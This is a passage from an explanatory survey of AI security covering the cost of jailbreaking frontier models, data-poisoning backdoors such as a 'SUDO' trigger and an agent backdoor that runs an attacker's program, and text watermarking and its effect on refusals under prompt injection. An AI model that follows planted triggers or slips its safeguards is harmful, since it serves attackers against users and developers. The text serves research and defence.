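### What an attack costs

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, states that its testers found universal jailbreaks in every system they had tested. This supports critics who conclude that safeguards always fail eventually. Defenders reply that a safeguard is useful if it takes long enough to defeat. The institute's testers needed ten minutes to jailbreak one system for biological misuse, using a publicly known weakness. A different system, released six months later, took them more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new method. The testers expect a novice to need far longer.

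Models' resistance to attack has increased, but unevenly. Davies (2025) reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that getting past safeguards took about five hours for biological misuse but ten minutes for other harmful content. Davies, who leads the institute's testers, attributes the gains to engineering effort rather than to more intelligent models. In the institute's data, a model's score on a hard science test explained only about 10% of the variation in its resistance to attack.

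An automated attack can also lower the price again. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* described the first automated attack to defeat Anthropic's classifiers, and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5, without using a human-written jailbreak for those classifiers. The only feedback the attack requires is whether the classifier blocked each attempt. A run cost about $330 against Anthropic's system and $210 against OpenAI's.

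Those prices leave out months of development. A researcher at a leading AI company took several weeks to reproduce the attack, even with the institute's help. Each run took at least 660,000 queries, sent from accounts that the companies had agreed not to ban. Ordinary accounts would probably have been shut down, although the distillation campaigns show that a determined organisation can keep thousands of accounts going. The institute therefore advises developers to look for suspicious patterns across many requests, as well as judging each one separately. Both companies have since added protections against this attack.

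Later results do not show a steady rise in the effort needed to break safeguards. In spring 2026, the institute's testers broke the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in about six hours, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). That time can't be compared directly with the seven hours for biological misuse, because the requests were of a different kind. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* adds that the jailbreak worked on every malicious request in the test, and that the institute could not verify OpenAI's final fix. The security company Penligent reports that OpenAI disclosed universal cyber jailbreaks found in every round of the institute's tests before the launch of GPT-5.6. OpenAI fixed the ones it knew of, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

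The price also depends on the model attacked. In July 2026, the research group FAR.AI tested leading models with 1,000 random and 500 expert-guided combinations of 67 known techniques. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded more than 75% of the time in at least one of five fields, such as chemical weapons or hacking. Random combinations produced 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, at about $58 each, and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about $278 each. With expert guidance, the totals were 385 for Grok and 231 for Gemini. Neither approach produced any for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

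These were fixed attacks, so a clean result shows only that a model resists known methods. Timm and colleagues also found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, which the institute's testers had broken in six hours. OpenAI had updated its safeguards in the meantime, but the tests also differed, because the institute's team could develop a new attack against that system. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but these figures are also weak evidence of how well Astra would resist attacks designed for it.

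In tests, the safeguards companies have invested in heavily, especially those against biological weapons, now stop people who copy a jailbreak from the internet. Experts need hours or weeks to get past them. A skilled team with time and money can still succeed, and a working jailbreak can spread to people who could never have found it themselves. Attackers can also switch to a less protected model, or download an open-weight model and cheaply remove its refusals.

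The UK AI Security Institute values safeguards mainly because they give others time to prepare for a dangerous ability before it becomes widely available. In December 2025 it estimated that open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. Even perfect safeguards on closed models would delay misuse by little more than that, unless developers also find a way to keep dangerous abilities out of open models.

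## Backdoors planted with 250 documents

Jailbreaks and hidden instructions target a finished model, but an adversary can also poison the training data, much of which comes from web pages that anyone can write or edit. The usual aim is to plant a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. A developer's tests will miss it unless they happen to include that trigger.

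Researchers used to express the amount of poison an adversary needs as a percentage of the training data. In 2024, for example, Zhang, Rando and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of it. Developers train larger models on more data, so if an adversary needed a fixed percentage, the largest models would be the hardest to poison. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published strong evidence against this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They reported that 250 documents planted a simple backdoor in models of every size they tested.

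### Seventy-two models and one trigger

The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. Souly and colleagues trained each from scratch on about 20 tokens per weight, a ratio earlier research recommended for making the best use of computing power. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half as much data and on twice as much. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in each dataset and ran every combination three times, which gave 72 models.

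The trigger was the word "SUDO" in angle brackets. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens. A model that learned this pattern would write gibberish after the trigger. Anthropic explains that researchers can measure this behaviour during pre-training, whereas many other backdoors, such as one that makes a model write insecure code, show up reliably only after fine-tuning.

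The measure was perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. If $p_t$ is the probability of each token given the text before it, then for $n$ tokens

$$\text{perplexity} = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{n} p_t\right)^{-1/n}$$

A perplexity of 50 means the text is as hard to predict, on average, as a random choice among 50 equally likely tokens. The researchers had each model continue 300 excerpts with and without the trigger. They considered the text noticeably worse if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

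With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised the perplexity of the output by about 240 for the smallest model and roughly 400 to 500 for the others, so the larger models were, if anything, easier to poison. With 100 documents, the attack failed at every size. The 7-billion and 13-billion models both began to produce gibberish after training on a little over 100 poisoned documents, although the larger one had by then been trained on almost twice as much clean text.

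### Why a percentage misleads

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000. The smallest model trained on 12 billion tokens and the largest on 260 billion, which gives these poisoned shares:

$$\frac{420{,}000}{12 \text{ billion}} = 0.0035\% \qquad\qquad \frac{420{,}000}{260 \text{ billion}} = 0.00016\%$$

Applying the smallest model's percentage of poisoned documents to the largest model would give an estimate of about 5,400 documents, nearly 22 times as many as an attacker needs. The older figure of 0.1% would give about 155,000.

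The number of poisoned documents needed probably stays constant because the trigger hardly ever occurs in clean text, so more clean text teaches the model little about what should follow the trigger. Larger models also learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution of the poisoned documents.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with other backdoors. They continued training Pythia 6.9B with poisoned text that made it switch from English to German. Success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, regardless of whether these made up 0.1% or 5% of the data. When they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to do the same, 50 to 90 poisoned examples brought the success rate above 80%, whether the dataset held 1,000 examples or 100,000. Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers*, report that a small, constant number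 of poisoned examples is also enough to backdoor the kind of classifier Anthropic uses to block jailbreaks.

However, the number of poisoned examples needed can vary. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, it ranged from 20 to 90 depending on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* describes a different attack that seems to depend on the percentage of poisoned examples. It worked as well with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples as with twice as many of both, but that result alone could also mean that 2,000 poisoned examples were already enough.

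### A harmful backdoor in an agent

The 2025 experiment left three large gaps. It tested a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish, which is a nuisance rather than a serious harm. Its largest model had 13 billion weights, which is small by current standards, and these models did not get the further training that turns a raw model into a product.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, studied a harmful backdoor in models that received further training. They trained three models on 100 billion tokens each, with 0.1% of the tokens poisoned, then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a user's computer. The planted behaviour was to download and run a program from the attacker's server. One trigger was a rare string of characters that an attacker would have to place in something the agent reads. The other was any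 file path containing a particular company's name, which could occur on the victim's computer without the attacker's help.

| Model size | Success with company name in path | Success with rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

An attack counted as successful if it worked at least once in 32 attempts. This standard favours the attacker, but a widely used agent would encounter the trigger many times. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests and almost never ran the attacker's command without the trigger.

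These results show that a dangerous backdoor can survive clean training, but they don't show that 250 documents are enough to plant one. The poisoned data totaled 100 million tokens, about 240 times as much as in the gibberish experiment. When Hu and colleagues cut it to 2,500 documents, or about 500,000 tokens, the rare string worked on only 1.4% of prompts, compared with 20.0% in a matching run with the full amount. They ran this smaller test only once and did not try the file paths with so little poison. All three models also trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment doesn't show whether the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant as datasets grow.

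Other studies disagree on how model size affects poisoning. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* compares 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights, and the larger ones learned harmful behaviour more readily from poisoned fine-tuning data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tested poison planted in public web discussions to make models favour one named entity over another. With 0.1% of tokens poisoned, a model with 65 million weights preferred the chosen entity 73.9% of the time, up from 55.3%. It kept about 40% of this shift after clean fine-tuning, but models with 709 million and 1.3 billion weights kept less than 15%. Fine-tuning may correct such a bias more easily than a backdoor because the bias affects ordinary answers, while a backdoor stays inactive unless its trigger appears.

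### How a backdoor causes a leak

Yan and colleagues classify backdoor attacks as active privacy attacks because the attacker causes the leak by manipulating the training data, even without querying the model. If the clinic's assistant runs on a poisoned model and a stranger emails the clinic a message containing the trigger, the assistant could copy patients' details from its context into a reply. The EchoLeak email had to contain instructions, which a filter might have recognised, but this email needs only the trigger because the instructions are already in the model's weights.

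An agent like the one Hu and colleagues built could leak far more, because the attacker's program could read any file the agent can. The attacker can also change that program after the model's release. Nobody has yet shown that a few hundred documents are enough to plant such a backdoor, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* warns against treating the gibberish result as proof that so few documents could make a leading model steal data.

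### When clean data strengthens the poison

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that clean data can strengthen the effect of poisoned data in fine-tuning. They told the model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, but earlier research had shown that a model can pick up a trait by training on such output if a copy of the same model wrote it.

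A fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on these lists never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 clean lists, which the original model had written for other users without the German instruction. After training on the mixture, the model answered in German for 72.0% of the prompts that mentioned Michael and for none of the others. More training did not have this effect. Neither did using twenty times as many poisoned lists without any clean ones, which gave a rate of at most 4.0%.

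Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean lists help the model to identify the trigger. In the poisoned data, the number task and the name Michael always occur together, so either could explain the hidden trait. Training attributes it mainly to the task, which is the more prominent of the two and doesn't occur in ordinary chats. The clean lists contain the same task without the trait, which leaves the name as the better explanation. In their simplified model, the share of the trait that appears when a chat contains the trigger is

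$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

$n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ ranges from 0 to 1 with how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants $a$ and $c$ reflect how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the trigger. With the researchers' illustrative values of $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, the formula gives about 3% for 5,000 poisoned examples alone. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises this to 76%, while adding unrelated examples leaves it at 3%. In the experiment, general instruction data likewise had no effect when it replaced all the clean lists. But the formula doesn't explain why another model, Gemma 3 4B, learned the backdoor from 50,000 poisoned examples without any clean ones.

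The effect also occurred with harmful behaviour. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen on examples of a model cheating at small tasks under an instruction that invited it to cheat. When trained on these examples alone, Qwen gave misaligned answers (ones showing harmful aims its developer did not intend) 6.7% of the time under that instruction, compared with 4.3% before this training. When four fifths of the examples were clean, the rate rose to 15.7% under the same instruction but stayed at 4.5% under an ordinary one.

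This is compatible with the 250-document result, because Souly and colleagues mixed their poisoned documents with plenty of ordinary text, which probably gave their models the contrast they needed. Clarke and colleagues tested mainly two small language models and did not test pre-training. Still, their results expose a weakness in the common precaution of checking a supplier's data by fine-tuning a model on it alone. A developer who does this may find nothing wrong, then create a backdoor by training on a mixture of that data and clean data.

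### Checking, filtering, searching and retraining

In a poisoning attack, unlike a jailbreak, the attacker has to move first, so the developer can inspect the data and the trained model after the attacker has committed to a method. Anthropic therefore considers poisoning "somewhat defense-favored".

Provenance checks, which establish where training data came from, are most practical for fine-tuning, because the datasets are smaller and the developer usually knows the suppliers. For pre-training, a developer can favour trusted sites over anonymous pages, but this excludes much useful text. Trusted sites can also be poisoned. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens.

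Even an imperfect filter forces the attacker to plant more documents. If an attack needs 250 documents and a filter removes 99% of the poison, the attacker must plant about 25,000. But this assumes that the filter catches each document independently, and a filter that misses one style may miss every document written in it. Random gibberish is easy to spot, but Hu and colleagues' most effective poison was ordinary prose, with no unusual format for a filter to recognise. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) showed that training data can pass an automated safety screen and still make a small research model misaligned.

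In a trigger search, a defender looks for inputs that make the finished model misbehave. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10<sup>15</sup> possible triggers of three tokens, so the defender needs clues from the model's weights or outputs. Inputs similar to the trigger can provide a clue if they also cause misbehaviour. In Clarke and colleagues' cheating experiment, an instruction that only resembled the trigger produced misaligned answers 9.5% of the time. But similar strings rarely activated the backdoor that made Pythia switch to German once the model had trained on more clean text. A defender who doesn't know what the backdoor does also has trouble recognising when an input has triggered it.

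Further training has the most mixed record. Souly and colleagues nearly eliminated the German-switching backdoor in Pythia by fine-tuning the model on German questions with English answers, but they had the advantage of knowing which behaviour to correct. Hu and colleagues write that the earlier team's backdoors survived such training, which contradicts that team's own results. Ordinary clean training weakened the German-switching backdoor only slowly, and Hu and colleagues' backdoor survived all three stages of clean training. Training can also hide a problem. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that common remedies reduced or eliminated misalignment in existing tests, but could leave it in place for prompts that resembled the original training data.

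The most dependable protection for agents, as with prompt injection, is to limit what the model can do. Hu and colleagues recommend running agents in isolated environments with few permissions and checking risky commands before they run. These limits work whatever the trigger is, but they don't help against a backdoor that only changes what a model writes, such as one that makes it recommend the wrong drug.

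## The SynthID-Text watermark in Gemini and Claude

Like a backdoor, a text watermark depends on a secret, in this case a key held by the model's provider. The provider uses the key to steer the random choice of tokens. The text still reads normally, but anyone with the key can later test it for the resulting pattern. Google has marked Gemini's text this way since 2024, with a scheme called SynthID-Text. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that new Claude models would use a version of the same scheme.

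### Green lists

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023) describes an earlier scheme that is easier to follow. Before each new token, a program feeds the previous token into a hash function, which returns a number that looks random but is always the same for the same input. The program uses this number to put a fraction $\gamma$ of the vocabulary on a "green" list and the rest on a "red" list, then adds a constant $\delta$ to the logit of every green token. This makes green tokens more likely, but the lists change from token to token, so readers don't notice particular words appearing too often.

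The detector rebuilds the lists and counts the green tokens, and it does not need the model to do this. In an unmarked text of $T$ tokens, each token has a probability of $\gamma$ of being green. The expected number of green tokens is therefore $\gamma T$, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}$. If the detector finds $g$ green tokens, it calculates

$$z = \frac{g - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

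Suppose a text has 200 tokens, half the vocabulary is green at each step, and 130 of the tokens are green. The expected number is 100 and the standard deviation is about 7.07, so $z$ is about 4.24. If the tokens of an unmarked text behave like independent coin tosses, only about one such text in 90,000 would score this high.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested a model with 1.3 billion weights and found that a $\delta$ of 2 gave an average $z$ above 5 after only 35 tokens. They used beam search, which compares several possible continuations and keeps the best, whereas chatbots usually sample one token at a time.

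A larger $\delta$ makes the watermark stronger but distorts the text. Suppose a model is writing a program and gives the correct next token a probability of 99%. If that token is red and all the alternatives are green, a $\delta$ of 2 raises the chance of a wrong token from 1% to about 7%. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) cites a study in which a watermark of this kind made generated programs fail more of their tests. Marking only the tokens at points where several were plausible largely solved the problem.

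### Random choices that a key can reproduce

In 2022, Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working at OpenAI, had proposed a different approach that does not change the logits. It uses a secret key and the last few tokens to calculate the random numbers for sampling. Someone with the key can recalculate these numbers later, but they look random to everyone else.

Blopig's *Claude now watermarks its text* gives the formula. The key and the recent tokens produce a number $u_i$ between 0 and 1 for every token $i$ in the vocabulary. If the model gives token $i$ a probability of $p_i$, the program picks the token with the largest value of

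$$u_i^{\,1/p_i}$$

For example, token A might have a probability of 0.6 and token B a probability of 0.4. If $u_A$ is 0.5 and $u_B$ is 0.7, the values are about 0.32 and 0.41, so the program picks B. Over many contexts it picks B 40% of the time, exactly as ordinary sampling would.

The chosen tokens tend to have high values of $u$, and the detector looks for this by adding up $-\ln(1-u)$ over the text. In an unmarked text, each token contributes 1 on average. When a marked model chooses between two equally likely tokens, the chosen one contributes 1.5 on average. After 100 such choices, the expected total is 150 instead of 100, five standard deviations above the average for unmarked text. But a token that the model is certain to write is chosen whatever its value of $u$, so it contributes 1 on average and provides no evidence.

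Hindustan Times' *Watermarking AI-generated text is getting easier* reports that, in theory, as few as 20 words can be enough to identify machine-written text. This requires the model to have a wide choice of words at almost every step. An awkward side effect of the scheme is that, with a fixed key, a user who sends the same prompt twice gets the same answer, unless the provider adds another source of variation. OpenAI built a text watermark but decided not to release it.

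### The tournament

SynthID-Text also calculates its random numbers from a key, but it selects the next token in a knockout tournament. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, describe the steps:

1. A hash function turns the key and the last four tokens into a seed.
2. From this seed, the program calculates a score of 0 or 1 for every token in the vocabulary. It calculates a separate set of scores for each round of the tournament.
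3. The program draws candidates using the model's ordinary probabilities. A tournament with three rounds needs eight candidates, and a likely token may be drawn several times.
4. The candidates meet in pairs. In each pair, the token with the higher score for that round wins, and a random draw settles ties. The winners meet in the next round, and the program writes the last one left.

Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds. With that many rounds, drawing every candidate would take more than a billion draws per token, but software can instead calculate how each round changes the tokens' probabilities. On a model with 7 billion weights, this calculation made generating each token 0.57% slower.

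One round between the same two tokens, A (0.6) and B (0.4), shows how the method works. The program draws two candidates. Both are A with a probability of 0.36, both are B with a probability of 0.16, and there is one of each with a probability of 0.48. The scores then determine B's chance of winning:

| Score of A | Score of B | When B wins | Probability that B wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | B is drawn at least once | 0.64 |
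| 1 | 0 | Both candidates are B | 0.16 |
| 0 | 0 | Both are B, or B wins the tie | 0.40 |
| 1 | 1 | Both are B, or B wins the tie | 0.40 |

The four combinations of scores are equally likely, so B's average chance of winning is 0.4, the same as its original probability. But the winner has a score of 1 in 62% of cases, compared with 50% for a token chosen without the key. In general, the probability that the winner of the first round has a score of 1 is

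$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{4}\left(1 - \sum_i p_i^2\right)$$

The sum is the chance that both candidates are the same token, in which case the scores make no difference.

To test a text, the detector recalculates the scores and averages them over all $T$ tokens and all $m$ rounds:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{mT}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{\ell=1}^{m} g_\ell(x_t, r_t)$$

Here $g_\ell(x_t, r_t)$ is the score of token $x_t$ in round $\ell$, given the seed $r_t$. The average for unmarked text is close to 0.5, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1/(4mT)}$ if the scores are independent. For $T = 200$ tokens and $m = 30$ rounds, this is about 0.0065. An average of 0.52 would therefore give a $z$ of about 3.1, which about 1 in 1,000 unmarked texts would reach.

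Each round reduces the randomness left in the model's word choice, so later rounds add less evidence of the watermark. *TextSeal* (2026) therefore gives the early rounds more weight when it scores text marked with SynthID-Text. Google's method also includes a trained detector that can outperform a plain average of the rounds' scores.

### What the average proves about quality

B's average of 0.4 is the basis for the claim that the watermark does not affect quality. This result holds for any number of rounds and tokens, as long as each match has exactly two candidates. With three candidates, B would win 0.784 of the time when only B scores 1 and 0.064 of the time when only A does, which would raise its average to 0.412. Dathathri and colleagues offer such a version for cases where detection matters more than quality, but Google uses the two-candidate version in Gemini.

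The proof concerns an average over many seeds, but with one key and one context, the scores are fixed, so B's chance of winning the round is 0.64, 0.16 or 0.4. The other 29 rounds change it further. If the same four tokens came up again, the same words would have the advantage again, which can make a text repeat itself. The program therefore skips the watermark when a context has already occurred in the same answer.

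With this precaution, every possible answer is as likely, averaged over all keys, as it would be without the watermark. This guarantee applies to each answer on its own, but users who ask the same question under the same key get answers that are more alike than usual. A provider can reduce this effect by also skipping contexts from earlier answers, but this takes more computation and makes the watermark harder to detect.

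Most people who want one good answer will not notice any of this. It matters more when a researcher generates hundreds of answers to get a varied set, or when a small change in wording determines what an agent does next.

### Google's tests

Google announced its text watermark in May 2024 and published the method that October. Before publication, Dathathri and colleagues tested it on live traffic by sending a random share of Gemini queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to an unwatermarked one. They compared users' ratings of about 20 million responses. The watermarked model's thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher and its thumbs-down rate 0.02% lower, and neither difference was statistically significant.

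They also had a small open-weight model, Gemma 7B, answer 3,000 questions with and without the watermark, and asked people to compare the answers. The raters showed no significant preference on grammar, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality.

The live test is large, but it covers only answers that users chose to rate, and a thumbs-up does not mean that a program ran correctly. Nemecek and colleagues add that Google ran the test itself and published only totals. They also point out that the mathematics guarantees equal quality on average for this version, so the result mainly confirms that the software works as designed.

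Dathathri and colleagues compared SynthID-Text with Aaronson's method on three open-weight models. For texts of the same length and at a false positive rate of 1%, they detected more of those watermarked with SynthID-Text. The advantage was largest at low temperatures, where the models' output was less varied. Google's released detector classifies texts as watermarked, not watermarked or uncertain.

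### Anthropic's version for Claude

Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains the scheme with the unfinished sentence "The weather today was cold and…". Claude might continue with "overcast" or "grey", and a random number would normally decide which. The watermark changes only where that number comes from, and it never makes Claude use a word it would not otherwise have considered. Anthropic compares this to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of dice. The moves are still random for the players, but someone who knows the digits can recognise the game afterwards.

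Claude models launched since 2 August 2026 mark their text, as European Union law requires. They do so worldwide because Anthropic does not yet have a durable way to limit marking to the EU. Older models are to start marking their text over the coming months. Anthropic promised a public detection service but gave no date.

According to Anthropic, the watermark adds no hidden characters or extra tokens. Outsiders can check this by inspecting Claude's output, and Nemecek and colleagues report that such checks support the claim. Anthropic also says that the watermark does not identify users. The published method contains no information about them, but a provider could give each customer a different key and later see which key matches a text. Outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic does this.

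Anthropic says its internal tests found that the watermark had no effect on the content, creativity or readability of Claude's text, but it gives no figures and otherwise relies on Google's results. It has not disclosed how many rounds Claude's version uses or how many candidates it compares in each match. Customers can't switch the watermark off, so they can't compare Claude's answers with and without it.

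### Short, predictable and edited texts

Nemecek and colleagues therefore tested Google's public software on two open-weight models. They used 500 general questions and 364 programming problems, with ten attempts at each problem. To measure how much answers vary by chance, they compared two runs without the watermark that differed only in their random numbers.

For prose, the watermark made no more difference than changing the random numbers. For programs, it had no measurable effect on Gemma, but Llama solved 3.1 percentage points fewer problems with the watermark, a statistically significant drop. The detection figures use a false positive rate of 1%. As in membership inference, an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

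| Measure | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Marked prose detected after 200 tokens | 39% | 39% |
| Marked prose detected after 400 tokens | 59% | 56% |
| AUC for prose, full length | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| AUC for programs, full length | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Correct programs without the watermark | 61.4% | 63.8% |
| Correct programs with the watermark | 61.8% | 60.7% |

These detection rates are low for a test that might be used to accuse someone. Nemecek and colleagues scored texts with the plain average, so Google's trained detector might do better. But Dathathri and colleagues note that the next token tends to be more predictable in larger and more advanced models, which leaves less room for a watermark. Claude's text could therefore be harder to detect than text from these two small models.

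**Length.** A longer text contains more choices, and $z$ grows with the square root of their number. If every choice were like the one between A and B, the detector would need about 310 tokens to reach an average $z$ of 4.24 using only the first round. It would need fewer using all 30 rounds, but a text message would still be too short.

The watermark is weaker in predictable text. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", only "Mathematica" is right, so the watermark has no effect there. If a model gives one token a probability of 99% and another 1%, the winner of the first round has a score of 1 in 50.5% of cases, compared with 50% in unmarked text. Reaching the same $z$ would then take more than 180,000 tokens. Code consists largely of such predictable tokens. In Nemecek and colleagues' test, between 25% and 31% of the programs were identical with and without the watermark.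 Anthropic says code generally carries less of the watermark, though comments can carry it. It also says the effect on the code itself is negligible, which fits the result for Gemma better than the one for Llama.

**Editing.** Replacing a token removes the evidence it provided and changes the seed for the next four tokens. If someone replaces 10% of the tokens at random, only about 59% of the tokens still provide evidence ($0.9^5$), and a $z$ of 5 falls to about 3. At 20%, it falls to about 1.6. Rewriting a single paragraph does much less damage because the detector can still use the rest of the text. This fits Anthropic's statement that light editing probably won't remove the watermark completely but a full rewrite will. Someone trying to remove the watermark can do so more efficiently than by replacing tokens at random.

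**Proofreading and translation.** When Claude corrects only the grammar of a text, it mostly copies the author's words, and its corrections may be too few for the watermark to be detected. In a translation Claude chooses every word, so the result carries the full watermark even if a person wrote the original. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) gives the example of a press office that writes its own press releases and has Claude tidy or translate them. The detector can't distinguish these from press releases that Claude wrote. Blopig warns that a journal that treats the watermark as proof of ghostwriting would mainly harm researchers who write in their own language and have Claude translate.

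A negative result is even less informative. If a teacher tests 1,000 passages of 200 tokens, of which Claude wrote 100, and the detector performs as in Nemecek and colleagues' test, it flags 39 of Claude's passages and nine of the others. Claude wrote 61 of the 952 unflagged passages, so a negative result only lowers the chance that Claude wrote a passage from 10% to about 6%. An unflagged passage could also come from another company's model, which would use a different key or no watermark.

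The stated false positive rate also depends on assumptions about the text. Tables, standard phrases and reference lists repeat the same sequences of tokens, so their scores are not independent and the usual formula underestimates how much the average varies by chance. Counting each repeated sequence only once would solve this, and Blopig asks whether Anthropic does so. Performance may also vary between languages. Dathathri and colleagues found SynthID-Text consistent across languages, but Nemecek and colleagues cite tests of text watermarks in 11 languages in which both quality and detectability varied.

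### Traces in models trained on marked text

A model trained on watermarked text can also pick up the watermark. The tournament preserves probabilities only on average over many seeds, but a provider may use the same key for billions of answers. With the same key, the tournament favors the same continuations whenever the same four tokens recur. Those continuations are unusually common in the answers, so a student model trained on this text learns to give them slightly higher probabilities, even though its developer doesn't have the key.

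*Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander et al., 2024) showed that fine-tuning on watermarked text can be detected with high confidence, even when as little as 5% of the fine-tuning data carries the watermark. This result required access to the fine-tuned model's weights.

The trace is faint, but a tester can make up for this by collecting more of the student's output. Suppose the teacher used green lists that contain half the vocabulary, and 50.5% of the student's tokens are green instead of 50%. In a text of 200 tokens, this raises $z$ by only 0.14, too little to distinguish from chance. Over a million tokens, it raises $z$ by 10. The tester should count each combination of context and token only once, because phrases that the student repeats could otherwise be mistaken for evidence of the watermark. A trace of SynthID-Text may be fainter than one of green lists, since a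 sequence of four tokens recurs less often than a single token.

A provider could use such a test against a competitor suspected of distillation. *TextSeal* describes a watermark designed partly for this purpose. But a trace would only show that marked text was in the training data, not how it got there. Many people publish Claude's answers on the web, so a developer could pick up the watermark from an ordinary crawl without querying Claude. The strength of the trace would help distinguish the two cases, because distillation usually involves far more of one model's text.

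A watermark test could also attribute the student model's text to Claude. A trace as weak as the one in the example would hardly change the result for a single essay. According to Blopig, it is an open question whether the effect is measurable with realistic training data.

### Guardrails and tool calls

The quality tests do not show whether the watermark affects which requests a model refuses. Lasso Security's *The Provenance Tax*, published on 17 September 2026, describes the first prominent test of this since Anthropic's announcement. Andrea Siposova, the researcher who wrote it, sent the same harmful requests to open-weight models with and without SynthID-Text, using the version meant to preserve quality. She also tested how well the models used tools. She found changes in both areas, which varied with the model and the key, and called the effect "sampling drift".

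According to Computertrends' *AI watermarky mohou měnit chování chatbotů*, the watermark made relatively little difference when a request was plainly harmful. Under prompt injection, some models refused less often. *Watermarking IA* (Blanco, 2026) reports that compliance with harmful requests increased by at most 12.5 percentage points. It also reports that "churn", the share of cases in which the marked and unmarked versions behaved differently, rose from 6.0% to 23.5% for Gemma 3 27B under prompt injection.

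Computertrends adds that tool-calling accuracy fell in six of seven models, though Lasso puts the number of models tested at six. The overall drop was not dramatic. The watermark caused some calls to fail and others to succeed, and these changes partly cancelled out.

Churn alone does not show that the watermark does harm, because a model that samples its answers can respond differently to the same request even without a watermark. If such a model complies with each harmful request with a probability of 13.6%, two independent runs will differ in $2 \times 0.136 \times 0.864 \approx 23.5\%$ of cases. Lasso reports that, on some models, the watermark changed behaviour more than changing the temperature did. This comparison is useful only if both changes involve new random numbers. A better control is to compare two unwatermarked runs with different random numbers, as Nemecek and colleagues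 did for quality.

The increase in compliance is more worrying, because chance alone should raise a model's refusal rate about as often as it lowers it. But 12.5 points is the highest figure from several models and keys, so it is partly due to chance.

The mathematics also limits what the study can show about the method itself. If the software works as designed, the chance that a single answer is a refusal, averaged over all keys, is the same as without the watermark. Some keys will make a model more compliant and others less so, which fits Lasso's finding that the effect depends on the key. A difference in the average that persisted over many keys would point to a fault in the software or to something the guarantee doesn't cover, such as an agent that writes many answers in a row.

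A company that uses one key can't rely on this average, because any weakness the key causes affects all of its users. The start of an answer may be particularly sensitive to the key. Chat software usually puts the same few tokens before every answer, so one key could favour the same first word each time. The model becomes safer if that word begins refusals more often than helpful replies, and easier to misuse if the opposite is true. This would explain why the key matters so much, but Lasso's published findings don't establish that it is the cause.

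Anthropic's claim that the watermark has no practical effect on quality is well supported for ordinary prose, at least for the published method. The support is weaker for code, given the result for Llama. Anthropic's explanation offers no evidence about refusals or tool calls, because the tests it mentions concern content, creativity and readability. Lasso's study doesn't refute the claim because, as Xakep's *Из-за водяных знаков LLM могут стать уязвимее к промпт-инжектам* (2026) points out, Siposova did not test Claude or Anthropic's version of the software. She recommends that developers repeat their attack tests with the watermark switched on, but does not conclude that watermarks make models unsafe.

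Those tests should use the key the developer intends to deploy, because results with another key may not carry over. A provider could test several keys and reject any that weaken refusals. It could also leave the first few tokens of each answer unmarked, which would remove very little of the evidence used to detect the watermark in a long text.

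## Removing and forging watermarks

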